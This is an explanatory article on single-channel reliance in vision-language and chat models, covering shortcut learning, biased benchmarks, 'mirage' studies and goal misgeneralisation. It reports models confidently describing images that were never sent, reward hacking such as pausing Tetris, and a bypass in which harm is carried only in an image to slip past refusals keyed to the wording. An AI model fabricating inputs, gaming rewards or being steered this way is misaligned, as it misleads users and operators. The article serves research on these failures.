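# Shortcut reliance on a single input channel as an alignment failure

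## Channels, training signals and shortcuts

Many machine-learning models receive several inputs at once. A vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images, gets a photograph and a question about it. A commercial chatbot gets standing instructions from the company that deploys it and a message from the user. Developers train such models by scoring their answers, and a model can often score well using one input while the others barely affect its output. Single-channel reliance occurs when one input determines the output although the task requires another input or a combination. It counts as a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers and users intend, when the neglected input should have governed the behaviour.

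### Input channels

An input channel is a part of a model's input that an experimenter can remove or replace without changing the rest. Some channels are modalities, such as text, image and audio. Others are message roles or distinct parts of one text.

The standard example is an image paired with a question. Given a photograph of a tennis court and the question "What sport is this?", a model needs the question to determine what kind of answer to give and the photograph to determine the answer itself. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) described an early such system as a two-channel model, with one network for the image, another for the question and a final layer that merged their outputs.

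A caption and the pixels it describes are a less obvious pair, because both can contain the same information. If the caption is "a red bus" and the picture shows one, a model can answer a question about the colour from either. Testing the model with a wrong caption is the only way to tell which one it used.

Both channels can also be text. A chat model receives a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, and a user turn, which is the message from the person using the model. A homework service for children might ban gambling advice in its system prompt, and a user might then ask for betting odds. The model processes both as one long string with markers between the parts, but the operator expects it to follow the system prompt when the two conflict.

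### Three kinds of training signal

A training signal is whatever training optimises: a label, a demonstration to imitate, or a reward. Large language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus. Developers then train them further to turn them into assistants. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes three methods for this further training. Many developers use the three in sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models trained this way, whose data and code were published in full.

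In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts paired with good responses from a demonstrator, and training makes each successive word of those responses more probable. The score compares only the model's predictions with the demonstrator's words, so it is the same whether or not the demonstrator looked at a photograph before writing "tennis".

Preference training starts from pairs of answers and a record of which answer in each pair people preferred. In the classic version, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and its scores then train the first model. Lambert points out that preference training scores whole responses, whereas imitation works word by word. The people comparing answers see the prompt and can mark down an answer that contradicts the picture. But they judge only the answer, so two identical answers to the same prompt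 earn the same credit, whichever input the model used to produce them.

In training by verifiable reward, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose first version was trained by rewarding correct final answers and a required format, deliberately with no constraint on the reasoning in between. For VLMs, *HopChain* (2026) defines the usual reward as a function R(o, a), where o is the model's response and a the reference answer. R equals 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. The image influences o but is not an input to R. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed that a VLM can improve substantially even when it doesn't see the images during training. They trained it on geometry problems with a plain gray canvas in place of every picture.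 When they tested it with the real pictures, it had improved 78% as much as it would have from training on real pictures.

Some rewards depend on more than the final answer. The full *DeepSeek-R1* recipe included a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, and a safety score that covered both the reasoning and the answer. But written reasoning is also model output, and none of these scores measures which input the output depended on.

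### Different rules with identical scores

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to answer a request only when both its text (channel A) and its attached image (channel B) are harmless. Suppose also that in every training example, the two channels are either both harmless or both harmful. The table lists three rules the model might learn.

| | Text (A) | Image (B) | "Follow A" | "Follow B" | "Combine both" |
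|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | harmless | harmless | answer | answer | answer |
| In training | harmful | harmful | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Only after training | harmless | harmful | answer | refuse | refuse |
| Only after training | harmful | harmless | refuse | answer | refuse |

All three rules get every example right, both in the training data and in a test set that the developer sets aside from the same data. Even a million more examples of the same kind would not distinguish the rules, because they give different answers only when the channels disagree.

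*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. Let X be the input, Y the correct output and ℓ a penalty for error. Training searches for a rule f with a small expected penalty, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where the average runs over the training distribution. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many rules with nearly the same R. Here X is the pair (A, B), and R is zero for all three rules in the table, so the training data give no reason to select the rule the developer wanted. D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification in production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets a network's starting state. The resulting models scored about the same on held-out data but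 diverged on tests designed to probe the learned rule.

D'Amour and colleagues separate this from a case in which the data favour the wrong rule. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had used to mark the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried some of the doctors' knowledge, so a rule that used it scored better in training than one based only on the skin. The same can happen with channels. If the wording of a question predicts the answer where the photograph is blurred, a model can score better by using the wording. In the table, no rule scores better than the intended one, but others score equally well, and the way networks learn determines which one a model adopts.

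### Shortcuts

The usual definition of a shortcut, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), is a decision rule that does well on the training distribution but fails under changed conditions where the intended rule would still work. An overfitted model, by contrast, fits its training examples but fails on new ones from the same source, so an ordinary held-out test catches the problem. A shortcut passes that test, and exposing it takes data unlike the training data, or "out of distribution" data.

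Their demonstration uses small pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. People who look at the pictures assume that the task is to classify by shape, but the other rules fit the training data equally well.

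Geirhos and colleagues also recount an anecdote about laboratory rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using fine differences in colour, which was surprising given their poor colour vision, but they lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for odour. Sight and smell had carried the same information, and the rats were rewarded for a correct turn whichever sense they used.

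Single-channel reliance is one kind of shortcut. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them takes a different kind, since cow and grass reach it through the same image. Answering from one channel is not always a shortcut, however. A model can properly name the capital of France without using an attached holiday photograph. Geirhos and colleagues extend the idea of shortcuts to reward hacking, raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. For example, a program that was supposed to learn Tetris learned to pause the game so that it could never lose.

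### Early cases in vision and text

Researchers met the problem early in visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about photographs. Many answers in VQA, a large public dataset released in 2015, could be guessed from the question alone. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". For questions that began "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the picture scored 87%, because the people who wrote the questions could see the picture and tended to ask about things that were in it.

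Models trained to answer questions about images often gave the same answer to a question across different images. Agrawal and colleagues tested questions that occurred with at least 25 different images. For 56% of these questions, their simplest model gave the same answer for at least half of the images. Two models with attention, a mechanism that weights particular regions of a picture, did so for 42% and 40%. Some of this repetition was harmless, since people asked "What covers the ground?" only when there was snow. Agrawal and colleagues remarked that the behaviour was in a sense correct, because the models were trained to capture the statistics of the dataset.

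One response was to change the data. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had paired clip-art scenes so that the same yes-or-no question had opposite answers, and Goyal and colleagues extended the method to photographs and all types of question to build VQA v2. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that sees only the question gives the same answer for both pictures in a pair, so it must get at least one wrong. This question-only model's accuracy fell from 48% on the old data to 41% on the new, and that of the 2016 VQA challenge winner fell from 60% to 54%. After retraining on the balanced data, the winner recovered to 59%, but the question-only model still reached 43%, so balancing had weakened the cue in the question without removing it.

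Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, pointed out that training and test questions still had similar distributions of answers, so a model could still benefit from favouring common answers. They re-sorted the existing data into new splits, called VQA-CP for "changing priors". They put questions of the same type with the same answer together in either training or test. "Tennis" might then be the usual sport in training and "skiing" in the test, while the photographs were of the same kind in both. On the version built from VQA v2, the question-only model's accuracy dropped from 43% to 16%. A widely used attention model that received the image also lost 27 points, dropping from 52% to 25%. The 2016 challenge winner fell from 60% to 36% but remained 20 points above the question-only model, so the image was contributing something.

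Language researchers found the same pattern in tasks without images. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The answer should depend on both sentences. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypothesis alone. On six of ten datasets, it clearly beat always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, one of the largest, it scored 69%, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

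The people who wrote the sentences introduced the clues. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that crowd workers often used "nobody" or "no" when they needed a contradiction, and replaced "dog" with "animal" when they needed an implied sentence. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that language models leave similar clues when they write such data.

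A hypothesis-only baseline proves that a dataset permits the shortcut, but not that a model with access to both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by splitting the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples that it got wrong. The best full model scored 93% on the first group and 73% on the second. The gap suggests that the model used clues in the hypothesis. But 73% is far above the one in three expected from guessing, so the model must have used the premise too.

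How much current models depend on the image varies with the benchmark. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on visual benchmarks with no image. On the questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered accuracy by 34 to 61 percentage points.

### When a shortcut becomes an alignment problem

In these early cases, the damage was an inflated score. The stakes are higher when the model neglects a channel that should control its conduct. For example, a user might photograph two labelled bottles of chemicals and ask in innocent words how to mix them. The harm is evident only from the image, so a model that learned to refuse based on the wording of requests would have no cue to refuse. This case, the third row of the table, is rare in training, but that offers little protection because someone who wants the dangerous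 answer can create the conflict between text and image on purpose.

The neglected channel may instead be the one that carries the instruction. If operators and users nearly always wanted compatible things during training, a model that obeyed the user's message would have scored as well as one that gave the system prompt priority. The difference would appear when the two conflicted, for example when a user of a children's homework service kept asking for help with gambling.

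The channel a model neglects may carry the evidence it needs. For example, a sarcastic speaker's face and voice can contradict the words. *Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a transcript to muted video lowered VLMs' accuracy by 46 to 53 points on clips chosen because the words mislead.

In cases like these, the model may have the ability it needs but apply it in response to the wrong cue. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, argue that the data used to turn a predictor into an assistant show that a behaviour should occur but seldom show when. They report that when a user asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct sum. The model had done the arithmetic correctly, but something in the form of the question had triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Because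 that cue was within a single message, this is a shortcut but not single-channel reliance. Murray and colleagues also studied Tülu 3, an open model, and because its training data are public, they could trace many such errors to particular patterns in the examples it had learned to imitate.

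## What counts as relying on one channel, and how it is measured

A model relies on a single channel, over some set of inputs, when the correct output depends on a second channel but the model's output does not. Suppose a user sends photographs of bananas with the question "What colour is this banana?" A model that answers "yellow" for a yellow banana, a green one and a brown one is relying on the question and what it learned about bananas in training. The same model may read the photograph correctly when the question is about a bus, so the term describes behaviour on particular inputs, not a fixed trait of the model.

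Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a formula for how far a model's answers depend on the image:

G = E[ KL( p(· | Q, V) ‖ p(· | Q, V′) ) ]

Here p(· | Q, V) is the model's probability for each possible answer, given the question Q and the image V. V′ is a second image, drawn independently from the images that could accompany the same question. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. G is zero exactly when changing the image never changes the answer probabilities.

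A G of zero is a fault only if the task requires the image. The conditional mutual information I(Y; V | Q) measures how much the image reveals about the correct answer Y to someone who already knows the question. A model shows single-channel reliance on the question when G is near zero on inputs where I(Y; V | Q) is not. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best model that ignores the image has a training loss exactly I(Y; V | Q) higher than the best model overall, so when this quantity is small, training barely penalises ignoring the image.

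### Cases that look similar

Two channels are redundant when both contain the answer, as with the red bus and its caption. Using only one of them does no harm until they conflict.

A model may also ignore a picture because it cannot make it out, for instance when the lettering on a sign is too small. This incapacity can look just like reliance on the text. An experimenter can tell the two apart by asking the model to describe the picture, or by asking a question whose wording gives no hint of the answer. If the model succeeds, it can read the picture and is failing to use it elsewhere.

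*MIRAGE* defines hallucination as filling in unsupported details within a valid frame, such as adding a dog to a description of a real photograph. A model that relies on a single channel can still give correct answers. If it answers "yellow" when asked the color of a banana, without using the image, it will be right for most bananas.

Finally, a dataset may be solvable from one channel, as the hypothesis-only classifiers showed for natural language inference. We can't infer from this property of the data how any particular model solves it.

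### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Information theory gives a more exact account of what each channel contributes. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts. For channels A and B and a correct answer Y:

I(A, B; Y) = U_A + U_B + R + S

U_A and U_B are the unique parts, each available from only one channel. R is the redundant part, available from either channel, and S is the synergistic part, available only from the two together.

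- **Unique:** a photograph shows a car's number plate, and the accompanying text never mentions the number.
- **Redundant:** a caption reads "a red bus" and the picture shows a red bus.
- **Synergistic:** a speaker says "great job" in a contemptuous voice, and only the clash between words and tone reveals the sarcasm.

The clearest synergistic case is an artificial one in which the task is to say whether two fair coin tosses match. Either toss alone gives zero bits of information about the answer, and the two together give one bit.

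Channel A alone provides I(A; Y) = U_A + R. Subtracting this from the total removes the redundant part and leaves I(B; Y | A) = U_B + S, which is what B adds once A is known. Ahmed and colleagues use this quantity for images, and it explains why a model can ignore a redundant channel without raising its training loss. The decomposition has a practical weakness: an experimenter can estimate I(A; Y), I(B; Y) and I(A, B; Y), but these three values do not determine the four unknowns. Solving for them requires a further definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed several that disagree.

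### Ablation, swap and conflict tests

Most experiments therefore measure changes in a model's output instead. An ablation test removes or blanks one channel. If accuracy falls, the channel was contributing, but if accuracy holds, the model may have been ignoring the channel, or the remaining channel may have carried the same information. A blank image is also an unusual input, and a model's response to it may reveal little about how the model treats real photographs.

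A swap test replaces the input in one channel with the same channel's input from another example, chosen so that the correct answer changes. For example, the experimenter keeps a question about the color of a banana but replaces the photograph with one of a green banana. If the answer changes to "green", the model used the photograph. If it stays "yellow", the model either neglected the photograph or couldn't read it, and the experimenter can tell which by checking whether it can read the new photograph. Suitable pairs are hard to find, so paid workers picked them by hand for VQA v2. Swapping at random takes less work, but a random picture will often contain no banana, and then the only good response is to point out the mismatch.

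Ahmed and colleagues showed that a model can pass a blank-image test and still fail a wrong-image test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, on ordinary questions with their proper images, and on the same questions with a black image and a target response that declined to answer. Afterwards, the model never answered as if a black image supported its answer, but it did so for 92% of real but wrong images. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 37% for wrong images of the same kind and 25% for wrong images from another field. The model had learned to recognise black images, so a developer who ran only the blank-image test would have wrongly concluded that it was checking whether the image supported its answer.

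In a conflict test, the two channels indicate different answers, as when a caption reads "a blue bus" above a picture of a red one, and the experimenter records which channel the output follows. Wang and colleagues used this method when they added misleading transcripts to muted video. A conflict test shows which channel takes priority, but a model that follows the caption may still have processed the picture and given it less weight. Whether following the caption is an error depends on which channel the model should have followed, which the experimenter has to specify in advance.

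### The conditional utilisation rate

A fourth measure changes the signals inside the network. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, studied networks with two branches, each of which processes one modality and makes its own prediction. Connecting layers pass information between the branches, and the final output averages the two predictions. To measure how much one branch depends on the other, Wu and colleagues replaced the signal arriving from the other branch with its average over the training set, so the branch had only its own modality to distinguish one example from another.

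Let A(f₀) be the accuracy of the branch for modality m₀ with the connection working, and A(f₀′) its accuracy with the connection cut. The conditional utilisation rate of the other modality, m₁, is the share of accuracy that disappears:

u(m₁ | m₀) = [A(f₀) − A(f₀′)] / A(f₀)

In one network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth readings, the rate for depth given colour was 0.63, and the rate for colour given depth was 0.01. A colour branch that scored 80% with its connection to the depth branch would drop to about 30% without it, while the depth branch would lose only about 1% of its accuracy without colour. Wu and colleagues concluded that the network relied almost entirely on depth.

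As with ablation, a low rate can also mean that the second modality had nothing to add. In one control, which used networks trained on two identical copies of one modality, the difference between the two rates was spread symmetrically around zero over repeated runs. With different modalities, the average difference was roughly 0.1 to 0.4 in absolute value, depending on the task. An imbalance in a single trained network may therefore be due to chance, and an imbalance in the same direction over many runs is better evidence that training favours one modality. The method also needs a network with separate branches and predictions, so it can't be applied directly to a VLM that processes image and text in one sequence.

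### What 23 benchmarks require

In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) used random swaps to test 23 multiple-choice benchmarks of questions about images. They measured accuracy with the matching image and question, with a random image, with a random question, and with both replaced. They preferred swapping to blanking because it keeps each channel a normal input and breaks only the connection between them. Each answer was the majority vote of three open models from 2024, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

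Only four of the 23 benchmarks required both channels throughout, meaning that replacing either one reduced accuracy to about the level of random inputs. One of them, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions about the same images with the answers balanced, a design similar to VQA v2's. On the others, accuracy often stayed well above that level when one channel was replaced. With a random image, accuracy was 35 points above the random baseline on AI2D, a set of questions about scientific diagrams, and 26 points above it on GQA, a test of reasoning about everyday scenes.

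Models could also often succeed without the proper question. On MMBench, a broad test of visual skills, models given a random question still scored 41 points above the baseline. In one example, the original question asks about the relationship between two creatures and offers "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory". The experimenters replace it with a question about where a giraffe is but keep the options, and the model still picks the one that fits the picture. The answer options are effectively a third channel, and the "image only" score depends on them. Madaan and colleagues argue that benchmark designers who tried to stop models from answering from the text alone often made it easier to answer from the image alone.

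Average scores also hid differences within benchmarks. COCO, a set of everyday photographs, was one of the four benchmarks that seemed to require both channels, but models did well on its questions about relative location without the right image.

The pattern persisted in larger and newer models. On MMMU, a set of college-level problems, the 34-billion-parameter model did better than the smaller ones both with the correct pair and with either channel replaced. Qwen3-VL, from late 2025, had similar one-channel scores to its predecessors. Madaan and colleagues suggest that models may be getting better at using single channels but not at combining them. But a larger model also has more general knowledge. If the question is about the layers of the Earth and the picture shows a brain, it is sensible to fall back on that knowledge, so a higher score there does not show that the model would neglect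 a relevant picture.

### Answers about images that were never sent

*MIRAGE*, released in March 2026, examined the extreme case in which the image is missing. It defines a mirage as an answer that describes a non-existent visual input without expressing uncertainty or noting that the image is absent. It tested only models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

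The researchers wrote a test set called Phantom-0, with 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to car number plates. They sent each question without an image or any warning that one was missing. A judge model, GPT-5, checked whether the response mentioned the missing image or showed any doubt. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither, and on average it exceeded 60%. For example, Gemini 3 Pro supplied a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342". When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

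The prompt's wording had a large effect on mirage rates. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90 and 100%. Consumer chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than the developers' programming interfaces, until the prompt included a line such as "Number of attachments: 1". The researchers used the same kind of line in a medical experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed five types of non-existent image, 200 times each. Its diagnoses leaned heavily towards disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The line was false, but a failed upload could create the same situation in real use.

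A high mirage rate shows that a model does not detect when a channel is empty. That is dangerous in a clinic, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on a single channel. A model could use every image it receives and still describe one when none is provided.

#### The mirage score

To find out how much benchmark accuracy depends on images, *MIRAGE* defines a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

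The averages of 70 to 80% in the previous section are mirage scores for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 across six benchmarks. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions (48%) correctly without images and 76% with them, which gives a mirage score of 63%. But the questions had four options, so random guessing would earn 25%. Counting only accuracy above that level, the model kept 23 of its 51 points without images, or 45%. The correction would be larger for the radiology benchmark, whose questions have yes-or-no answers. The multiple-choice instructions also required the model to select exactly one answer, so they did not allow it to object that the image was missing. The score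 measures how well a model can answer from text alone, and is weaker evidence of how the model uses an image when it has one.

#### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The researchers fine-tuned a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with every image removed. On a held-out test set, it outscored all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

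The small model cannot have read the X-rays, so the wording of the questions and options must predict the answers. This is strong evidence that the benchmark can be solved from text alone, but it does not show that the larger models solved it that way. The radiologists also had no chance to study 100,000 examples of how correct options are worded in the benchmark.

#### Telling the model to guess

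To find questions that don't need an image, benchmark designers often ask a model to guess the answers without one. *MIRAGE* compared this with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without this instruction in 23 of 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

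The researchers infer that the model has two modes, a cautious one for explicit guessing and one in which it behaves as if it had an image and picks up subtler patterns in the text. But the added sentence also included an instruction to write out the reason for the answer, so the comparison changed two things at once. Under either explanation, a test that tells the model the image is missing can underestimate how much the model can infer from the text alone.

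#### Removing the questions that text can answer

*MIRAGE* proposes a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models more fairly. Each model takes the benchmark without images, the experimenters discard every question that any model answered correctly, and the models then answer the remaining questions with images. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, B-Clean removed 74 to 77% of the questions from three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two of them.

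Luck accounts for part of that. If three models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five models. It flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, but would have flagged 70% if the models had guessed independently. On open-ended questions that were not yes-or-no, it flagged only 17.5%. This figure better indicates how often the text gave the answer away, because lucky guesses are unlikely on such questions.

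The scores on the remaining questions are still informative because a model that used only text would mostly repeat answers already known to be wrong. GPT-5.1 scored 67% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, so the images were changing its answers there, usually for the better. It scored 15% on the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, down from 62% on the full set.

### Newer models

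*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested several models released after those in *MIRAGE*. It posed each question four times: with the correct image, a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image from a different field, and a black image. It reported mirage rates of 57% of all cases for Claude Opus 4.8, 69% for Kimi K3 and 73% for GPT-5.4. The highest possible rate was 75%, because a quarter of the cases had the correct image. As a share of the cases without a valid image, the rates are 76%, 92% and 97%.

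These figures are probably too high, because the judge checked only for expressions of uncertainty in the response and was not given the image. Ahmed and colleagues tested this type of text-only judge on responses that explicitly said the picture was the wrong one, and it still labelled about two thirds of them mirages. For ten open models, the text-only judge put the rate between 70 and 98%, while their own judge, which was given a description of the image, put it between 45 and 88%. Human reviewers found that both judges overcounted.

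Miah and colleagues also asked the models to first classify the image as related to the question, unrelated or blank. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 88% of cases, Kimi K3 in 87% and GPT-5.4 in 82%. Inability is therefore a poor explanation for these models' mirages, since they could usually recognise a useless image when asked but often failed to do so unprompted. Inability remains a plausible explanation for BLIP-2, a much older and smaller model that classified only 25% correctly.

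GPT-5.5 is harder to assess. When Ahmed and colleagues withheld the images, it returned an empty response to 79% of questions. But it also returned an empty response to 38% of questions with the image attached, under a limit of 128 output tokens, so they rightly did not count empty responses as abstentions.

### Two models with the same scores

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly with images, and both answer the same 60 correctly from the text alone. Those 60 include questions like "What colour is this banana?", asked about a picture of a yellow one. Both models have a mirage score of 75%, in the middle of the range that *MIRAGE* reports. One, the text-first model, uses the image only when the wording does not suggest an answer. The other, the always-look model, uses the image whenever there is one and otherwise falls back on the wording.

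| Test | Text-first model | Always-look model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct image, 100 questions | 80 correct | 80 correct |
| No image, 100 questions | 60 correct | 60 correct |
| New image that changes the answer, 60 text-answerable questions | 0 follow the image | up to 60 follow the image |

Removing the image makes both models fail the same 20 questions, so ablation cannot tell them apart, even question by question. A swap test on the other 60 questions can distinguish them. When the picture shows a green banana, the text-first model still answers "yellow", while the always-look model answers "green". The swap test would not help on the 20 questions that need the image, because both models use the image there.

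For the swap to be fair, the new picture must fit the question and be clear, since a careful reader of a blurred photograph might reasonably answer yellow. The experimenter must also leave out questions whose answer no picture can change, such as the capital of France. The test applies only where the text makes an answer likely but not certain. On those questions, the text-first model shows reliance on a single channel, even though it uses images well on other questions and has the same overall accuracy as its rival.

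### Looking for mirages inside the network

If a model has an image but answers from the text, its output may look entirely normal. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict some property from the activations, on two open vision-language models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

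The researchers first needed examples of mirages with the image present. They ran each question with and without its image, and labelled the response "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, or "non-mirage-like" if the run without the image produced a statement that the image was needed. To keep the probes from learning only which topics go with which label, they had another model rephrase each question four times. They then looked for pairs of phrasings about the same image that had different labels.

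A linear probe trained on these pairs predicted the label with 72% accuracy for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the responses reached 65% and 52%, so the activations contained somewhat more information about the label than the wording did. Probes trained on the difference between activations with and without the image reached 92% and 77%. These higher accuracies are less surprising, because the labels came from comparing those two conditions.

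Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, the text leads it to form an internal representation of an image that isn't there, and it answers from that. Their evidence is that probes worked best on a radiology benchmark whose short questions reveal little. They measured this with a Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

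A positive value means the question alone makes the correct answer more probable. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on the radiology benchmark, so the model is very unlikely to have inferred the radiology answers from the questions alone. If the second kind exists, rewriting benchmark questions to remove clues would not eliminate it. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the division as a hypothesis and did not test it by altering the activations.

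The labels are also a weak point because they amount to an ablation test on single examples. The always-look model from the previous example would answer "yellow" with or without a picture of a yellow banana, so its response could easily be labeled mirage-like even though it had read the picture. A probe trained on swap-test labels would avoid this problem.

### Goal misgeneralisation and causal confusion

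Two older ideas in AI safety research both describe failures that arise when several rules fit the training data and the model learns the wrong one. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the reward comes from reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often still jumped over the obstacles and ran to the end, ignoring the coin.

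The coin and the end of the level were redundant cues in training, like a caption and a matching picture. But both reached the agent through the same screen image, so CoinRun is goal misgeneralisation without single-channel reliance. In the banana example, the model neglects a channel and gets a fact wrong, but nothing suggests that it has acquired a different goal. The two failures occur together when the neglected channel specifies the goal. An agent would show both if it received the instruction "fetch the coin" as text but learned to run right regardless of the instruction. A chatbot that competently fulfils the user's request but ignores the operator's system prompt is a similar case.

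Causal confusion arises when a model learns by imitation and mistakes an effect of the expert's action for its cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrated it with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained to copy the driver can predict braking very well from the light without learning to watch for pedestrians. When that model drives the car itself, it never brakes, because it waits for a light that comes on only after braking. De Haan et al. also added the expert's previous action to the learner's input in simulated control tasks and video games. Learners given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match the expert, or never did.

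If the dashboard light reaches the model as a separate input, relying on it is single-channel reliance. A swap test would reveal this by turning the light on while the road is empty and checking whether the model brakes. If the light is a few pixels in the camera image, relying on it is a shortcut within one channel. In either case, causal confusion differs from the banana example because the driving model's own actions determine its later inputs. One missed cue can therefore keep the misleading signal in place, while a wrong answer about a banana doesn't affect the next photograph.

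## Why training settles on the easiest channel

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, the penalty for error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the adjustment depends on how much error remains. If a network can get most answers right from one channel, the error soon becomes small, and so do the adjustments that would have led the network to use the other channel. Training can therefore end with a network that scores nearly perfectly but has barely begun to use the second channel.

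### A worked example

Suppose the correct output y is either +1 or −1, and two input channels carry the signals x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y. Either channel is enough to predict y perfectly, so the other is redundant. The only difference is that the first signal is three times as large.

The simplest model gives each channel one weight and predicts ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals (3w₁ + w₂)y. Take the squared loss, ½(y − ŷ)². Because y² = 1, this equals ½e², where e = 1 − 3w₁ − w₂ is the remaining error. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at these rates:

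dw₁/dt = 3e and dw₂/dt = e

Both rates contain e, so both weights stop changing when the error reaches zero, whichever channel removed it. If the weights start at zero, w₁ is always three times w₂. Training ends when 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. Substituting w₁ = 3w₂ gives 10w₂ = 1, so w₂ = 0.1 and w₁ = 0.3. Channel 1 supplies 3 × 0.3 = 90% of the prediction and channel 2 supplies the other 10%.

In a real network, a signal passes through several layers of weights in succession. A minimal imitation replaces each weight with a product of two factors, w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂, and starts the two factors of each pair at the same value. The gradient for one factor now includes the other factor, so da₁/dt = 3e·b₁ and db₁/dt = 3e·a₁. The factors stay equal, and the product rule gives:

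dw₁/dt = 6e·w₁ and dw₂/dt = 2e·w₂

Each weight now grows in proportion to its own size, like money earning compound interest. Dividing each equation by its weight and integrating shows that ln(w₁/w₁(0)) is always three times ln(w₂/w₂(0)), or:

w₂/w₂(0) = (w₁/w₁(0))^(1/3)

Suppose both weights start at 0.0001. By the end of training, w₁ has grown by a factor of about 3,330, to close to 1/3. The other weight, w₂, has grown only by the cube root of that factor, about 15, to 0.0015. Channel 2 supplies 0.15% of the prediction, compared with 10% in the one-layer model.

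| Factors per weight | Starting weight | Share supplied by channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3.2% |
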